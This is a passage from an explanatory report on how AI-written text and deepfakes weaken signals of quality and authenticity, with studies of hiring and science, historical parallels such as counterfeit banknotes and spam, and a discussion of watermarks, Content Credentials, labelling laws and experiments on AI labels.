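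As on Freelancer.com, the evaluators didn't become more sceptical overall. They rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, but gave the average writer a 45 per cent chance of being an expert whether or not ChatGPT had been involved, so they seem to have noticed the extra polish and discounted it. But they said they would pay about $2 more for an independent check, such as a background investigation.

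Evaluators judged writers from countries where English isn't a main language more accurately when those writers used ChatGPT. Poor English had been hiding these writers' expertise. Cowgill and colleagues think that non-native speakers who know the field get more out of the chatbot because they can steer it with the right technical terms.

How much AI helps depends on the task as well as the writer. On Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggests that AI often helps weak applicants most because many tests leave strong ones little room to improve. A strong applicant's cover letter, for example, is already about as good as a cover letter can be. On a test that left room for much better work, such as an open-ended data analysis, a skilled person with AI could pull further ahead.

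Dutch evidence suggests that readers may also not care much about the parts that AI improves. In *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 137 students wrote cover letters to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, some with ChatGPT and some without. Recruiters from those firms, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the ChatGPT letters about 0.2 standard deviations better but were no more inclined to interview the students. ChatGPT improved the openings and closings, but not the clarity or the motivation section, which recruiters cared about most. Nearly three quarters of the students had asked for help with the motivation section. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

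The students used a free model from 2024. A current one might well write a convincing motivation section, and recruiters would then no longer be able to rely on the part of the letter they find most useful. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect on interviews.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. Those asked to spot which ones had involved ChatGPT were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Telling recruiters that some applicants had used it didn't lower their ratings on average, perhaps because they already believed that 61 per cent of applicants did. When recruiters knew which applicants had used it, they gave higher ratings to the best unassisted letters and rated the assisted ones about the same as before. So recruiters still valued a good letter when they knew the applicant had written it without ChatGPT, but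 they couldn't identify those letters themselves.

### Reputation, and people who don't have one yet

Cui and colleagues found that employers relied more on reputation as they relied less on tailoring. The site gives each freelancer a score based on past jobs and reviews, and the link between this score and callbacks grew 22 per cent stronger. Its link with job offers didn't clearly change, so employers seem to use reputation mainly to decide whom to talk to. In Galdin and Silbert's records, the value of a good reputation score likewise rose from $28 to $46. This fits the reply that trust depends on sources, since employers who learn less from the text look at who wrote it.

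Employers can sensibly fall back on reputation, which predicted five-star work both before and after ChatGPT. But it doesn't fully replace the information in proposals. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything else an employer can see about a freelancer, including reputation, explains only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal. A freelancer with excellent reviews may be less suited to a particular job than one with none.

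Freelancers with no reviews presumably lose most. A tailored proposal was one of their few ways to compete with established rivals, and employers now give it less weight just as more newcomers are applying. But neither study measured how often newcomers were hired before and after the tool was introduced, so their loss is an inference from what employers now consider. Some newcomers may gain, since the tool helps people who write poorly but work well.

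Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a similar site, from 2021 to March 2026. They measured how well prices and profiles, which cover skills, education, past jobs and client ratings, predicted how many contracts the freelancers won. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the importance of the profile fell by about 8 per cent relative to unexposed work, while the importance of price rose by about 1 per cent. Siddiq and Zhang think clients care less about who does a job when AI standardises the result.

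Both findings can be right, because Cui and colleagues looked at whom employers contacted during five months of 2023, while Siddiq and Zhang looked at who won contracts over more than three years. The Upwork figure also combines ratings with everything else in the profile, so it doesn't show that ratings lost importance. If price is replacing reputation, newcomers could do better than the Freelancer.com results suggest, because they can offer to work for less. But the Upwork sample includes only people who already had work there in 2022, so it can't show how newcomers fared.

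Employers can get better information about applicants with more effort. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone to do the first 10 per cent of a job before offering the rest. Such a trial suits newcomers because they can show a sample of work instead of a track record. But trials take time, so an employer with 60 applicants for a $100 job can try out very few of them.

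Cui and colleagues warn that the market they studied adjusted easily because past reviews were so visible. First-time job seekers and university applicants often have little besides their writing for readers to judge.

### Scientific papers

Journal editors and reviewers have also relied on writing as a rough guide to quality. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues studied papers posted on three large preprint sites and estimated from the wording which ones a language model had helped to write. More complex writing went with a better chance of later journal publication among papers without such help, but with a lower chance among papers that had it.

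Editors who still treat sophisticated prose as a sign of quality will therefore misjudge some papers. But journal publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and reviewers who disliked AI-sounding prose could have caused part of the reversal.

Researchers also posted more papers once they began using language models, and the increase was largest among those who probably weren't native English speakers. As with Cowgill and colleagues' pitches, the models seem to remove a barrier that had little to do with the quality of the work. But Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors with more papers and fewer clues to quality will rely on authors' names and universities. That would undo much of these researchers' gains and hurt young scientists at little-known institutions most. The data don't show whether editors have started doing this.

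### Security reports to curl

For years the project behind curl, a free and very widely used program for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws in it. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in a blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI output and only about 5 per cent described a genuine flaw, a much lower share than in earlier years.

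Unlike the claims in a cover letter, a security report can be checked by looking at the code to see whether the flaw exists. But a chatbot can write a plausible report in seconds, while checking it takes several people's time. If three people each spend half an hour on every report and 1 in 20 is genuine, the project spends 30 hours of work for each real flaw.

The developers couldn't safely give everyone less attention, as employers had, because ignoring one genuine report could leave users open to attack. They first told people to disclose any use of AI and threatened to ban those who sent rubbish. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive for sending bad ones. Honest reporters lost the payment too, and it probably mattered most to people without a salaried job in security or a name in the field.

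AI has also produced some of the project's best reports. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and it led to dozens of fixes. Rogers could tell a promising result from a false alarm, which many people sending worthless reports evidently could not or did not try to do. His success fits the case in Cowgill and colleagues' model where experts gain more from AI than novices do. His expertise made his work stand out only because the developers could test what he sent.

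## How people coped with earlier kinds of cheap, convincing fakes

Historians can say how people adjusted to earlier kinds of easily made fakes, because readers, judges and shopkeepers had decades or centuries to do so. Employers and software developers have had four years to adjust to writing that is easy to produce. Early printed books, photographs, American banknotes before the Civil War, and email were all faked easily and convincingly. People kept using all four, but became choosier about whom they would accept them from.

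### Pirated books

Printing made it cheap to copy a text. By about 1525, Martin Luther found that unauthorised versions of his German Bible were appearing at ninety times the rate of his own printers' copies, according to Johns's *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*. Unlike a deepfake, a pirated Bible was mostly the author's own words, but a buyer couldn't know which ones. Even authorised printers felt free to depart from an author's copy. In 1631 the English king's own Bible printer left the "not" out of the seventh commandment and was fined.

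Johns concludes that piracy made any book hard to trust, and that readers coped by asking who had printed and sold it. In London the printers' and booksellers' guild, the Stationers' Company, gained a monopoly over printing in 1557. Members entered titles in its register, and could sue another member who printed a title they owned. England stopped licensing books in 1695, and copyright later replaced the old system. Natural philosophers had the Royal Society, whose members read and registered new work. From 1665 its findings appeared in a journal, *Philosophical Transactions*. Readers trusted an experiment more if gentlemen had witnessed it.

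These guarantees had drawbacks. People gave less weight to witnesses without rank, and authors depended on whoever controlled the presses. In 1545, the German botanist Leonhart Fuchs wrote a pamphlet for the Frankfurt Book Fair against the publisher Christian Egenolff, who had copied his plant illustrations. Egenolff's agents bought up every copy on sale there, and none survives. Isaac Newton rejected even the Royal Society's arrangements in the 1670s, which caused a crisis, Times Higher Education reports.

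The Fuchs story comes from *Authorship, Book History, and the Effects of Artifacts* (Neville, 2021), which disputes part of Johns's account. Johns's evidence is mostly from the later seventeenth century, and Neville points out that before 1557 thousands of people had happily bought anonymous books about herbs that were not in the guild's register. She also thinks authors often accused competitors of plagiarism to discredit them. If she is right, early readers were less worried than Johns suggests, although the guild and the learned societies still did what he says they did. In the other cases too, people who sell the genuine article have an interest in making fakes sound common.

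From Luther's Bible to England's first copyright act, in 1710, took nearly two centuries.

### Photographs of ghosts, and photographs in court

William Mumler probably made his first ghost photograph by accident. He seems to have reused a photographic plate without cleaning it properly, which left a faint image of Hannah Green, his future wife, beside his own, according to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*. He showed the picture around as a curious mistake, then said the figure was a dead cousin, and the couple went into business selling ghost photographs to the bereaved. Critics exposed him several times for reusing old negatives and passing off living people as dead.

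Showing people how a fake is made does little to persuade those who badly want it to be genuine. Ghost pictures could be made by double exposure, which art photographers used openly, and people bought the pictures as a joke. When New York prosecuted the spirit photographer William Mumler for fraud in 1869, prosecutors showed the court a picture of the showman P. T. Barnum with Abraham Lincoln's ghost, which another photographer had made by ordinary means, Rorotoko (2009) reports. The case failed for lack of evidence but ruined Mumler's reputation. Yet by his own account Lincoln's widow sat for him in 1872 under a false name, and a British photographer, William Hope, was still finding customers for spirit pictures after the First World War.

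The affair also did not turn people against photographs in general, which the *New York World* had feared. American lawyers have used them often since the 1880s, although judges disagreed for decades about what they proved. In *Udderzook v. Commonwealth*, a Pennsylvania court compared a photograph to a painted portrait. It let the prosecution use one to identify a man, provided somebody proved that it was taken from life and resembled him, and left the jury free to doubt it. In 1882 a Georgia judge was more enthusiastic. He admitted a picture of a murder victim's wound and wrote that he could not imagine "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun", according to Mnookin's *Photographs furnish evidence*.

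The rule that lasted is closer to Pennsylvania's. Mnookin explains in *Photographic Evidence* that someone who knows the scene, not necessarily the photographer, must testify that the photograph shows it accurately. Lawyers call this "pictorial testimony" because the witness adopts the picture as part of their testimony. The jury therefore relies on a person whom the other side can question and the court can punish for lying. For security camera footage of a scene nobody witnessed, many courts instead accept evidence of how the camera system works.

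The rule doesn't catch fakes if the witness lies, and it doesn't help someone who has a genuine picture but no witness. But it meant courts didn't have to decide whether photographs in general were trustworthy.

### Digital editing

Cutting and pasting photographs is nearly as old as photography. To show General Grant with his troops, one photographer put Grant's head on another man's body and pasted it onto a picture of Confederate prisoners, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Computers made such fakes quick to make and hard to detect. Reason's *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs* recalls an old prediction that lawyers would soon have every photograph thrown out of court because it *could* be a fake, but courts still use photographs.

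News agencies responded to doctored photographs with rules and punishments. In 2006 bloggers noticed that Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer for Reuters, had thickened the smoke in a picture of Beirut by copying parts of the smoke. Reuters dropped him and withdrew all 920 of his pictures from sale. In 2014 the Associated Press stopped working with Narciso Contreras, who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize, because he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture taken in Syria. Even though the camera had no bearing on the news, the edit mattered because customers can't inspect every file and rely largely on the agency's promise that nobody has altered any of them.

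Bloggers caught Adnan Hajj's doctored Reuters photos by looking closely, but it was the agency's severe response that made its other pictures believable afterwards. That severity harmed freelancers most, since an agency can drop them overnight.

### Ten thousand kinds of money

Before the Civil War the United States had no national paper money. State-chartered banks each printed their own notes, which a holder could exchange for gold or silver at the bank. By the late 1850s more than ten thousand kinds of note were in circulation, according to *Accept No Imitations*, an essay in Commonplace by the historian Stephen Mihm. New techniques let engravers copy printing plates exactly, and counterfeiters could often get the copies. Others used chemicals to remove a bank's name or a note's value, then put in a better one. An 1862 estimate put the number of kinds of bogus note at 5,902, and only 100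 of 1,300 genuine issues had not been counterfeited.

Before 1870, publishers brought out more than eighty "counterfeit detectors", pamphlets that described known fake banknotes so that shopkeepers could spot them. The pamphlets stopped some forgeries, but counterfeiters improved their work by studying the illustrations and sample signatures of bank officials, according to The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters*. Mihm thinks the most dangerous counterfeit is one that copies a safeguard the public believes nobody can copy.

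People came to distrust genuine banknotes, but mainly unfamiliar ones. If a shopkeeper expects one strange note in twenty to be worthless, a genuine dollar note from a distant bank is worth only 95 cents to him, and its honest owner loses 5 cents because of other people's forgeries. He still accepts a note from the bank across the street as a full dollar. In a radio interview, BackStory's *Segment from Bridge for Sale*, Mihm describes a saying among merchants that they would rather have a counterfeit note on a good bank than a genuine note on a bad one, because people would at least accept the counterfeit.

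People kept using paper money, and had little choice because coin was scarce. In *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes*, Bodenhorn (2023) quotes a Philadelphian who wrote in 1833 that people made 99 in 100 small payments with paper, and the ratio of paper money to coin rose from 12.6 in 1834 to 20.9 in 1859. But Bodenhorn found that most notes stayed within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them, so people mostly handled familiar notes. Philadelphia's brokers bought notes issued by banks 50 miles away at an average discount of 0.67 per cent, and at least half of those notes traded at no discount.

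Economic historians doubt the old picture of free banking as chaotic. Estimates put the expected loss on the notes of New York's "free banks" below 0.2 per cent, though losses when banks failed in Wisconsin in the 1850s came to 10.4 per cent. Because these figures measure the risk of bank failure rather than forgery, they show that most genuine notes in well-regulated states deserved trust, but not that fakes were rare.

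Nobody knows how common the fakes were. Guesses at the time ranged from a tenth to a half of all paper money. Doty (2007), a curator at the Smithsonian Institution, estimated that about a fifth of its 15,000 notes from the period were counterfeit. Fakes may be overrepresented in the collection, because banks redeemed genuine notes, while detected fakes could survive until collectors found them. A column reprinted by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society traces the popular figure of one in three, which the National Archives still repeats, to William P. Wood, the first head of the Secret Service, and calls it a self-serving lie.

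Banks tried their own guarantees. From 1824 the Suffolk Bank in Boston ran a clearing system that let notes from nearly every New England bank pass at face value. In 1842 New York required its country banks to appoint a bank in Albany or New York City to redeem their notes, which then traded in the city at about 99.6 to 99.8 cents on the dollar.

Counterfeiting declined after the federal government replaced state banknotes with its own currency. It began printing money to pay for the Civil War, and in 1865 Congress put a 10 per cent tax on state banknotes. Their circulation fell from $143 million that year to $4 million by 1867, according to Federal Reserve History's *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864*. Also in 1865, the government founded the Secret Service to hunt counterfeiters, and by the early twentieth century it had largely succeeded. A 1911 survey cited in Early American Crime's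 *Counterfeiting in the Early United States* found that only one thousandth of 1 per cent of paper money was counterfeit. Genuine notes were also easier to recognise because people had to learn only a handful of designs instead of ten thousand.

The losses fell on the people who knew least about money. A counterfeit note went from hand to hand until it reached someone who couldn't tell it was fake, often a recent immigrant who couldn't read English. Mihm says such people were also the most likely to be jailed for passing it.

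### Spam and forged email

Email made it almost free to write to a million strangers, and its original design let senders put any address in the "from" line. In a 2003 Pew survey, about half of American email users said spam had made them trust email less, and a quarter said it had made them use email less, but people kept using it.

Spam filters came first, scoring a message by its wording, its links and the record of the server that sent it. Since the early 2000s, they have learned from the messages that users mark as spam. Three standards then dealt with forged sender addresses.

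- With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- With DMARC, the owner tells receivers whether to deliver, set aside or reject a message if neither check confirms the domain in the "from" line.

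Engineers published the email authentication standards SPF and DKIM in the mid-2000s and DMARC in 2012, but Google and Yahoo didn't require bulk senders to use all three until February 2024. One reason for the delay is that a receiver who rejects unsigned mail will lose genuine messages as long as many honest senders don't sign theirs.

The standards verify which domain a message came from, but not whether its owner is honest. A fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from a bank's can pass all three checks, and so can one who breaks into a real account. Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to frauds that used hijacked or imitated business email. Filters also put some genuine messages from small mail servers in the spam folder because the senders are unfamiliar.

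### Better eyes or a better guarantee

| | Better eyes | Better guarantee | Time until the guarantee was widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed books | Readers checked a book for errors and signs of piracy | The guild's register, learned societies, copyright | Nearly two centuries |
| Photographs in court | Photographers showed how the tricks worked | A witness who vouches for the picture | A few decades |
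| Banknotes | Printed detectors, which also taught forgers | A national currency with its own police | About 70 years, and 40 more to suppress most fakes |
| Email | Spam filters, which work well | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | About 30 years |

In the first three cases, people coped mainly by relying on the guarantee. This supports the reply that trust depends on sources, and fits Habgood-Coote's account of press photography.

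Email spam filters succeed partly because a spammer has to send many similar messages, which gives the software a pattern to find. A forger who sends one cloned voice message to one person leaves no such pattern, so the success of spam filters is a poor reason to expect deepfake detectors to succeed.

Someone still had to detect fakes, because a guarantee works only if the people who abuse it are caught. The Secret Service had to recognise forged greenbacks, and lawyers had to question witnesses to expose lies. But specialists did this work, and ordinary people only had to know whom to rely on.

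The four cases are biased toward success because historians write about the problems that societies solved. Even those solutions were less complete than they now seem. Customers like Mumler's never disappeared. The guarantees also didn't make the content true. A registered book could be full of mistakes, and a genuine banknote could come from a bank with no gold.

The cases better support the view that each panic was exaggerated. Courts kept admitting photographs, Americans used more paper money every decade, and the highest estimates of counterfeiting came partly from people with something to gain. But publishers, judges and legislators acted because they took the fakes seriously, so the mild outcomes don't show that the worry was unnecessary. A loss that is small on average may also be large for the immigrant holding the counterfeit note.

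### What is different now

The clearest difference is speed. A remedy that takes a generation to adopt will arrive after the fakes have advanced several times. DMARC took 12 years to go from publication to requirement. When it was published in 2012, no program could generate a convincing photograph of a face. By the time Google required it, fraudsters were already staging video calls with fake colleagues.

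Counterfeiters needed plates, paper and people who risked arrest by spending the notes one at a time. Email has let fraudsters send deceptive messages at almost no cost for decades, so low cost by itself isn't new for text, though it is newer for pictures. But until recently, cheap messages were also crude, and they convinced few people because they were written for everybody.

Generators can now imitate particular people cheaply. Mumler relied on the widow in his studio to see a likeness in a blurred figure, but a cloned voice already sounds like the customer's own daughter. Fakes also harm the people they depict. An article for the American Historical Association notes that women are more likely to be victims of deepfakes than Barack Obama or Donald Trump. None of the four remedies would help a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video that every viewer knows is fake.

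Forgers have always tried to copy the guarantee as well as the goods, as counterfeiters did with bank officials' signatures. Most counterfeiting ended when policing made it dangerous or when guarantees became much harder to imitate. Guilds kept their own registers, witnesses had to appear in person, and only a domain's owner holds the secret key that signs its mail. People still treat logos, letterheads, and familiar faces and voices as guarantees, but these now offer no such protection.

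Rini's objection to the comparison, that people who doubted a photograph could turn to video, also applies to the other cases. Someone who doubted a banknote could take it to the bank and ask for gold, and someone who doubted an email could telephone the sender. Deepfakes threaten phone and video calls, which people used to check other things. Meeting in person and calling back on a number one already has are still good checks, but they work only if the person already knows the sender, so they don't help with a stranger's clip of a distant war.

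## Marking content: signatures, watermarks and labels

A viewer who can't question the stranger who filmed a distant war may still be able to check the file. Cameras, phones and AI generators can attach provenance, a record of an item's origin and edits, to what they produce. The record can be a signed note that travels with the content or a watermark hidden inside it. Platforms can use either one to label the content for viewers.

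### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its hundreds of members include Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, according to The Washington Post. The records are publicly known as Content Credentials and work in five steps.

1. A camera, phone or program creates a file and writes a record of how it did so, such as the device or software, the time, and whether generative AI made the content.
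2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture or sound, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which another organisation confirms whose key it is.
4. If someone later edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new record, puts the old one inside it and signs the result with its own key.
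5. A viewer's software checks the signature, checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts, and computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, somebody has changed the file since the last signature.

When The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, the record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouches for this exact file and its record, but not that the scene is genuine. A camera that films a deepfake on a good screen will sign the recording, and everything in the record will be accurate. A signing camera would also have signed Appert's pictures of actors posing as Communards. The device also has to be secure. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

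Nobody can produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's key, so a signature is hard to fake, as polish used to be. But it identifies the source, so someone who doesn't know or trust the signer learns little from a valid signature. This fits the reply that trust depends on sources.

### How a watermark works

Anyone can delete a signed record, and a screenshot creates a new file without one. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content.

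Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several next tokens are usually acceptable. A watermark influences which of these the model picks. In simplified form, Google's SynthID works as follows.

1. The model draws two candidates for the next token, each according to its usual probabilities.
2. A secret key, combined with the few tokens before, gives every possible token a score of 0 or 1 that looks random.
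3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, either one does.

To read the watermark, a program with the key works out the score of every token in a text and counts the 1s. About half the tokens in unmarked text score 1. If the two candidates are different tokens half the time, 62.5 per cent of the tokens in a marked text score 1, because the chosen token scores 1 three times in four when the candidates differ and one time in two when they are the same. A marked text of 200 tokens then has about 125 tokens that score 1. Only about 1 in 4,000 unmarked texts of that length would reach that count by chance. A marked text of 50 tokens has about 31, which 1 in 17 unmarked texts of that length would reach.

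The real system runs many rounds of this contest for each token, which strengthens the signal. It still works poorly on short texts and on passages with little choice of words, such as a list of capital cities. Rewording the text with another model removes most of the watermark.

To watermark pictures, sound or video, one neural network adds a faint pattern, and a second, trained with the first, learns to detect it even after cropping or compression. Finding the watermark shows that a particular company's generator made or altered the item, but not how much the generator changed or whether the item is true. A politician could therefore discredit a genuine but embarrassing photograph by using an AI editor to remove a lamp post from it, circulating the edited copy, and citing the watermark as proof that the picture is fake.

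### Whether marks reach the viewer

Platforms have promised for years to use these marks to label content. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 TikTok became the first social media company to agree to label AI content using Content Credentials. When The Washington Post uploaded its marked Sora video to eight platforms in 2025, none of them kept the credentials, and only YouTube gave any sign of the video's origin.

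Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run larger tests. In October 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos across five platforms, which correctly labelled 169. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

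Many failures happen because companies mark files in different ways. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, explains that Meta's generator wrote its mark in a part of the file that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't read. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, although both companies used the C2PA standard. People can also lose the credentials by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button kept them, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

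A label may also be easy to miss or misread. YouTube puts its disclosure in a video's expanded description, which viewers have to open. Sora printed its name on its videos, but the chatbot Grok wrongly identified one of them as authentic footage from "Sora News", a news programme that doesn't exist.

Indicator's tests probably overstate how well the system works against deception, since its staff were not trying to hide anything. A deceiver can strip the record first or use a generator that adds no marks. However, both audits predate the legal duties that began in August 2026, so platforms may do better now.

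Cameras and phones sign genuine pictures far less often than AI generators mark fake ones. Leica sold the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs every photo taken with its camera app, but most people film with older devices. Watermarks have spread faster among generators, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners.

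### What a missing mark shows

As long as most genuine files carry no mark, finding that a file is unmarked barely changes the chance that it is genuine. The table shows how likely an unmarked video is to be genuine in the bribery example, with 60 genuine videos and 270 fakes, assuming forgers can't get a camera's signature.

| Which videos carry a mark | Chance that a rumour with an unmarked video is true |
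|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Half of the fakes | 31% |
| Nine in ten fakes | 69% |
| One in ten genuine videos | 17% |
| Nine in ten genuine videos | 2% |

Marking fakes makes unmarked videos more believable, but only if the marks survive on the fakes that matter. Someone who fakes a video of a bribe has a strong incentive to remove the mark, so the first row of the table is more realistic for political deception than the third. Marks are more useful when people share a synthetic clip without meaning to deceive anyone.

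Signing genuine videos makes unsigned ones less credible. A signed video is almost certainly genuine, but if nearly all honest people sign, a viewer has good reason to doubt an honest person who didn't.

### What the law requires in December 2026

China, the European Union and California all have labelling laws in force, which place the duties on different people.

| | In force since | Who must add a hidden mark | Who must show a label |
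|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Companies that supply generators | Those companies, and platforms |
| European Union | 2 August 2026 | Companies that supply generators | Organisations that publish deepfakes or some kinds of AI text |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Companies that supply generators, for images, video and audio | Nobody yet, but generators must offer users a visible label |

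China's measures, which four government bodies issued in March 2025, place the strictest requirements on platforms. A platform must look for a hidden mark in what people upload and label the item as AI-generated if it finds one. If there is no mark but the user declares the use of AI, or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must label the item as possibly or suspected AI-generated.

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The duty to show a label is narrower. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) gives examples from the guidelines: a manipulated image of two real footballers outside what looks like a stadium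 needs a label, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't, because nobody would believe it. Text needs a label if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person with relevant expertise has checked its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies may choose to sign. Signatories must put both a signed record and a hidden watermark in images, sound and video, because neither is reliable enough alone. Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark, and texts of under 200 tokens need neither. Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their own marks, though they may restrict the tool for text to verified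 experts such as fact-checkers. Detectors that work without marks are optional because they aren't yet mature enough.

A fact-checker today has to try each company's tool in turn. According to IPTC (2026), the code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, and only C2PA currently meets the code's requirements for signed records.

The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list doesn't include xAI or Midjourney, whose generators appeared in the detection tests described earlier. Both companies must still obey the law, but they have to show that they do in some other way.

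The European rules leave two gaps. The labelling duty covers only professional use, so a private person who posts a deepfake doesn't have to label it. Suppliers of open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to remove the marks, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can ignore that advice.

California's AI Transparency Act also requires a free detection tool, and it first applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment effective 30 September 2026 removed that threshold and rewrote the rules on detection and provenance. The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* (2025) required large platforms to start looking for provenance data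 in January 2027 and gave makers of new cameras and phones until January 2028 to offer users a hidden mark for genuine recordings.

Companies have complained about the number of labels this will produce. Meta signed the European code but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026).

### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

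The laws rely on people using labels sensibly. Altay and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with news headlines and nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons. People rated a headline as less accurate when it carried an "AI-generated" label, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many people assumed the label meant that an AI had done everything without human supervision.

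In that experiment, the label made people more sceptical of every headline that carried it, without improving their ability to tell true from false. The human-written headlines were labelled falsely, which a careful platform would avoid. The more serious problem is that the label also lowered belief in true AI-written headlines, where it was correct. Later results vary. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts with AI-generated images, and another on health content in which labels had no clear effect overall.

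### Deepfakes that people know are fake

A label on a deepfake ought to do more, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments. Besides the general warning described earlier, they used a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Two experiments used the official's confession to taking a bribe, and the third used a vegan influencer's confession to eating meat. The table shows the share of people who judged the person guilty because of the video. In the control version, slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

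| | Bribe, 2022 | Bribe, 2023 | Meat, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control version | 12% | 10% | – |
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Genuine video, no warning | – | 90% | 83% |
| Genuine video, specific warning (false) | – | 66% | 79% |

The warning had a large effect, but about half of those who received it still relied on the deepfake. Between 45 and 54 per cent of people who accepted that the video was fake relied on it anyway, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain why people did so.

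The experiments probably overstate the problem. The official and the influencer were fictional, so viewers had almost no other information about them, and some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. In real life, the accused person would usually deny the confession, and viewers would often already know something about that person.

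The bottom row shows how a mistaken label could affect a genuine video. In the 2023 experiment, the false warning cut reliance on the genuine confession from 90 to 66 per cent. A platform that labels genuine footage as fake would therefore give the guilty person part of the liar's dividend, even if that person never denied the footage.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel. Warning viewers that the video was a suspected deepfake, with content "likely to be false", lowered their belief in the politician's guilt, but it remained well above that of people who saw no video.

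In the second experiment, a voice introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The fake still influenced people who saw the warning and heard about the convictions, but only about half as much as it influenced people who saw no warning and heard she was a doctor. Warned people also found the introduction less reliable, so their doubt had spread beyond the fake, though they had some reason to doubt both because the introduction was part of the same clip.

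### Showing the evidence instead of the author

Zhang and colleagues argue that labels address the wrong question, because readers who know that an AI wrote a text still don't know whether anything supports it. They call the underlying problem the "fluency trap", in which readers trust polished fabrications but discount accurate text once they learn that an AI wrote it. They propose instead a panel beside the text that shows how many of its claims have support and from which sources.

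They tested the panel in the polished-summary experiment described earlier. Each participant rated three summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The average ratings were as follows.

| | Fabricated summaries | Accurate summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
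| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The evidence panel helped people a great deal (d = 1.82), but the researchers had set it by hand to show strong support for every accurate summary and no support for any fabricated one. The result therefore shows that people will follow a correct indicator, but they might follow a wrong one just as readily.

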